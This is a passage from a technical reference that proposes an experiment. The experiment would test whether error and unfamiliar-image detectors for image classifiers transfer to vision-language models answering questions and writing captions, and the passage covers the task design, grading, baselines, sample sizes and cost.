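Detecting poor inputs separately is still useful. A blind user who learns that a photograph is blurred can take another one, but wouldn't know what to do from a low score alone. Wang and colleagues argue for identifying the source of uncertainty for this reason. Jaeger and colleagues also accept outlier labels when there is no underlying task whose errors matter. But a detector meant to find wrong answers has to be tested on wrong answers. For captions, this requires first deciding how much of a caption can be false before the caption counts as wrong.

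## What experiment would show whether a method transfers?

No experiment described so far runs the same detectors on the same images while changing the task from choosing a label to writing text. When a detector does worse in one study than in another, the cause could therefore be the task, the model, the images or the grading. The design below changes only the task, as far as possible. It is this reference's own proposal, based on existing benchmarks and their faults, and it has no results yet.

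### The same images in four tasks

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. The researchers showed ImageNet photographs to generative models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL with all 1,000 class names in the prompt, with four options, and with no options. Contrastive models such as SigLIP 2 chose from the full list. The study measured accuracy. To test whether a method transfers, it would need to add detectors and a fourth task, captioning.

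| Task | Prompt for a photograph of a husky | What counts as right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Choose the main subject from the full list of class names | any class that is in the picture |
| Multiple choice | What is the main subject: husky, malamute, Samoyed or wolf? | husky |
| Open question | What is the main subject? | husky, or another name for the breed |
| Caption | Describe this photograph in detail | people judge each claim separately |

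The first three tasks require the same fact, so any difference in a detector's results between them should come from the format. The open prompt needs a few example answers to show how specific the answer should be, as in Kisel and colleagues' version, because otherwise "dog" would also be right. Naming the main subject is still very close to classification, so the experiment should also include questions about details, such as the number of dogs or the colour of a collar, in both multiple-choice and open form.

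One generative model does all four tasks, and a contrastive model does only the first. Comparing the two models on labels shows the effect of changing the model, and comparing the generative model's labels with its open answers shows the effect of changing the task. The best contrastive model is the one that supplies the generative model's image encoder, the pairing that *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) used for LLaVA and BLIP models. A shared encoder isn't enough, though. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) combined two encoders with three language models and found that the choice of language model strongly affected how well LLaVA classified images. The generative model should be an open one, such as Gemma 4 12B, because several detectors need its token probabilities.

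The wrong options in the multiple-choice task have to be easy to confuse with the right one, or there will be almost no errors to detect. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 99.6% of the time when Kisel and colleagues picked the wrong options at random, and 90.7% of the time when they picked classes that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one. Collecting 1,000 wrong answers would therefore take about 260,000 questions with random options, but about 11,000 with confusable ones. Such questions are easy to make in bulk, and *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) derived about a million of them from existing classification datasets.

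ImageNet's original labels are not good enough for grading. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 of the photographs, and 38% showed more than one valid class. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. Another 4.3% of the photographs showed no valid class, and the study counted any answer to these as correct. A detector test should instead count any label for them as an error, because a good detector would flag these photographs.

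### Two labels for every item

Each item gets one label for whether its image is familiar and another for whether the output is right. Familiar images are ordinary photographs of classes on the list. Unfamiliar images are either photographs of classes the testers removed from the list or sketches and paintings of classes still on it.

The photographs of removed classes are the most direct test of whether OOD detection is still useful, because the model has to get them wrong in the label task, where their correct labels are unavailable, but can name what it sees when asked an open question.

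People should assign the familiarity labels, because selecting items with CLIP, as Lin and colleagues did, gives an advantage to any detector based on CLIP.

Ma and colleagues already sort CLIP's errors into those on clean, corrupted and attacked images. But they put all correct predictions into one group, so their data can't show whether a detector mistakes an unfamiliar image with a right answer for an error. The proposed test reports three AUROCs:

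- right against wrong outputs on familiar images
- right against wrong outputs on unfamiliar images
- familiar against unfamiliar images, using only items with right outputs

The restriction in the last line keeps testers from mistaking error detection for recognition of unfamiliar images. In the label task, the only unfamiliar images that can have right outputs are the sketches and paintings, so the testers should report detection of the removed classes separately.

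#### Unanswerable questions

Unanswerable questions form their own group because the right response is to decline. Each should be paired with an answerable question about the same photograph. If the photograph shows only a dog, for example, "What colour is the cat?" could be paired with "What colour is the dog?" The benchmark by Miyai and colleagues has multiple-choice questions of this kind, and Wang and colleagues list UNK-VQA as an open-ended source. Before using any of these questions, the testers should train a network on the question text alone and confirm that it can't tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones.

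For this group, the test measures how often the model declines to answer and, when it does answer, how well each detector separates those answers from right answers to the partner questions. All other AUROCs exclude refusals, so a detector can't raise its score by flagging "I can't tell".

#### Grading answers and claims

A language model can grade the labels and short answers if it has the reference answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade all their tasks, including multiple choice, so that differences in answer format would not affect the grades. Its grades matched human grades on 98.3% of 350 items.

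Even a low rate of grading mistakes matters when the model makes few errors. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the grader misgrades 2% of items at random. If 20% of the model's outputs are wrong, the measured AUROC is about 0.78. If only 5% are wrong, it is about 0.72, because more than a quarter of the items the grader marks as wrong are actually right. People should therefore check every answer the grader rejects and a random sample of those it accepts.

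Captions need human labels throughout. A model can't do the labeling, because all the detectors did poorly on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. A program splits each caption into claims, and people mark each claim as true, false or impossible to tell, the three options that Saito and colleagues used for sentences. The benchmark MHaluBench already has claim-level labels for both captions and answers to visual questions. *ZINA* (2025) reports that it has only 200 examples of each, so it could be used for a trial run.

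### How to adapt the four detectors

The classification detectors compare an image with a list of short texts, so a program turns each question and answer into a statement, such as "the collar is red". A caption claim is already a statement, and the program writes a question for it ("What colour is the collar?").

The program then builds a list of ten candidate answers. It starts with the answer being scored, adds any answers with different meanings from ten random samples, and fills the remaining places with plausible wrong answers that a language model writes without access to the image. No two candidates may mean the same thing. In the label and multiple-choice tasks, the class names or the four options serve as the list.

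The adapted version of **MSP** is the share of the ten samples that mean the same as the answer. The plain probability of the whole answer serves as a baseline below.

For **MCM**, a contrastive model compares the image with the ten statements instead of class names, still at a temperature of 1. The score for finding unfamiliar images is the highest probability. The score for finding wrong answers is the probability of the answer that the generative model gave, which may not be the highest.

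The number of candidates has to be constant because, at this temperature, the MCM score is always close to one divided by that number. It would be just over 0.5 with two candidates and about 0.1 with ten. If the list were longer whenever the samples disagreed, the score would mostly depend on the number of different answers and hardly on the image.

**A check against retrieved images.** In place of the labelled photographs in TrustVLM, by Dong and colleagues, the adapted version uses retrieved ones. It searches a separate photograph collection for the 16 captions closest to the statement, and averages the embeddings of their images into $P_s$:

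$$\kappa = \text{share of samples} + \cos(E_x, P_s)$$

where $E_x$ is the embedding of the user's image from the same encoder. The collection must not contain copies of the test images. A control version retrieves photographs for the question alone and ignores the answer. If it does equally well, the check only measures how typical the picture is for such a question.

**A trained error predictor.** ViLU, by Lafon and colleagues, can take any number of candidate texts, so it needs little change. Its inputs become the embedding of the image, the embedding of the statement, and a weighted combination of the ten candidate statements. It learns from graded answers, and errors have the weight

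$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{number of right answers}}{\text{number of wrong answers}}\right)$$

in the training loss, while right answers have a weight of 1. With natural logarithms, $w$ is 1.6 when the model is right 80% of the time and 3.0 when it is right 95% of the time.

The test should include two versions of this detector, because a trained detector may fail on a new task even if the method for training it still works. One version is trained only on labels and then scores answers and captions without further training. The other is retrained on graded examples of each task.

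The testers can first check their set-up by running CLIP ViT-B/16 on the label task. On ImageNet, MSP should get an AUROC of about 0.81 for finding wrong labels, and MCM about 0.70. Results far from these mean something is wrong with the images, the prompts or the code.

### What a detector has to beat

Each detector competes with three simple baselines:

- The length of the answer in words. For captions, the position of the sentence is a further baseline, since detectors tend to favour early sentences.
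- The text without the image. A small network sees only the question and the answer, and learns from the same graded examples as the ViLU-style detector.
- The plain sequence probability of the answer, or of the words in the caption that make the claim.

Wang and colleagues let separate training data decide whether more words should count as a warning, and the same rule fits here.

The testers also need a second image collection, prepared in the same way but from a different source, such as photographs taken by blind users. They use the first collection for every choice, including training, thresholds and which baseline is best, and report results only from the second. Then they swap the two. To test thresholds, they could choose one that limits errors to 10% on the first collection, apply it unchanged to the second, and report the actual error rate and coverage. This would check the threshold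 separately, because a detector can rank answers well on new data and still have the wrong threshold, as Rodriguez and Rohrbach found with SIEVES.

A detector succeeds on a task if its AUROC is higher than that of the best simple baseline and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. It transfers only if it succeeds both on labels and on at least one of the free-text tasks. Each detector should be judged on the job it does well in classification, which is finding unfamiliar images for MCM and finding errors for the TrustVLM-style and ViLU-style detectors. MSP is itself the usual baseline for labels, so its adapted version is tested only on whether grouping answers by meaning improves on the plain probability.

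Testing four detectors on two free-text tasks makes eight comparisons. Even if none of the detectors were better than the baselines, the chance that at least one would succeed by luck could be as high as 18%. A standard correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's, would control this risk.

The experiment should also test methods designed for free text, such as semantic entropy and asking the model whether each claim is true, on the same items. Their results don't affect whether a classification detector transfers, but there would be little reason to use a detector that transfers but performs worse than these methods.

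### How many items the test needs

A standard approximation gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ with $n$ right and $n$ wrong items:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{A(1-A) + (n-1)(Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2)}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For $A = 0.80$, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. With 150 items on each side, the standard error is 0.0256, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.05. This is within the range of 0.04 to 0.07 that Wang and colleagues measured with sets of about this size.

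| Items on each side | 95% margin | Gain the test would usually find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | ±0.050 | 0.07 |
| 500 | ±0.027 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | ±0.019 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | ±0.010 | 0.01 |

The last column is the true gain over a baseline that the test would detect four times out of five. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROC estimates, since both use the same items. If the correlation were higher, the test could detect smaller gains.

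A test with 150 items would probably miss a gain as large as the 0.048 that TrustVLM achieved over MSP on image classification, while a test with 1,000 would almost certainly detect it. Detecting smaller gains, such as the 0.02 to 0.03 that some image checks achieve on visual questions, would take more than 1,000 items.

The experiment needs enough images to produce the required number of errors. If a model answers 80% of the open questions correctly, 5,000 familiar images give 1,000 wrong answers. Captions by strong models require a much larger sample. GPT-5 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, so collecting 1,000 false sentences would take about 15,400 sentences. If the experiment scores single claims instead, it would need even more of them, because a false sentence usually also contains some true claims.

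Using many claims from each caption reduces the number of images needed, but claims about the same image are not independent. A blurred photograph, for example, may make several of them false. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) therefore keeps only one claim per image, which left it with about 500 items per model. Wang and colleagues instead compute the confidence interval by resampling whole images, which requires fewer images because all the claims can be kept. The interval then accounts for the dependence between claims, though it will be wider than the table suggests.

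### What the results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| The check against retrieved images finds errors in open answers, and the version that ignores the answer does not | Comparing images with images transfers |
| A detector succeeds on multiple-choice questions but not on open ones | It needs a fixed list of answers |
| The ViLU-style detector works only after training on the new task | The training method transfers, but a trained detector does not |
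| MCM finds unfamiliar images but not wrong answers | It can flag unusual inputs, but it shouldn't decide which answers to reject |
| A detector succeeds on open questions but not on captions | It works for short answers, but not for single details in a long text |

A result should count against transfer only if the whole interval for the detector's gain lies below half of its gain on labels, which is 0.024 for TrustVLM. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. For example, a gain of 0.02 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05 is inconclusive. With 1,000 items on each side, a detector with no real gain would typically get an interval from about −0.02 to 0.02, which is just narrow enough to stay below 0.024.

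A negative result would also apply only to the adapted version of the detector, because someone could find a better adaptation, such as a better way to choose reference photographs for "the dog is to the left of the chair". Each reasonable adaptation that fails makes it less likely that the idea behind the detector transfers.

#### Cost

Computing is the least demanding part of the experiment. Hoche and colleagues needed 4.7 seconds per question for an answer with ten samples. At that rate, 11,000 questions would take about 14 hours on one machine, and captions would take longer.

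Most of the work is labelling the captions by hand. If two people each label 15,400 claims at 30 seconds per claim, the labelling takes about 260 hours in total. Doing this for familiar and unfamiliar images in both collections would take around 1,000 hours. Unfamiliar images probably cause more errors, which would reduce the total somewhat, but any shortage of false claims would increase it. Writing the questions about details would take additional time.

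The testers could save money by running the first three tasks before paying for any caption labels. A detector that can't find wrong answers to simple open questions is unlikely to find a wrong detail in a caption, so only the detectors that pass would need testing on captions. Using a weaker captioning model would also save money, because it makes more errors and fewer captions would need labels, but the result might not hold for the subtler errors of current models.

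#### What the test would miss

Testing only one generative model can't show whether the results hold for others. Adding a second would roughly double the cost, because its captions would need new labels. The test could include closed models such as Gemini, but only with detectors that don't need token probabilities.

ImageNet is public, so the generative model may have been trained on its photographs and labels. The second collection should therefore include some photographs taken after the model's training ended.

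The questions are about what is visible, so they don't test errors of knowledge. Testing ambiguous questions would require another group of items with several acceptable answers. The claim labels don't cover omissions. To measure those, people would have to list in advance what each caption should mention.
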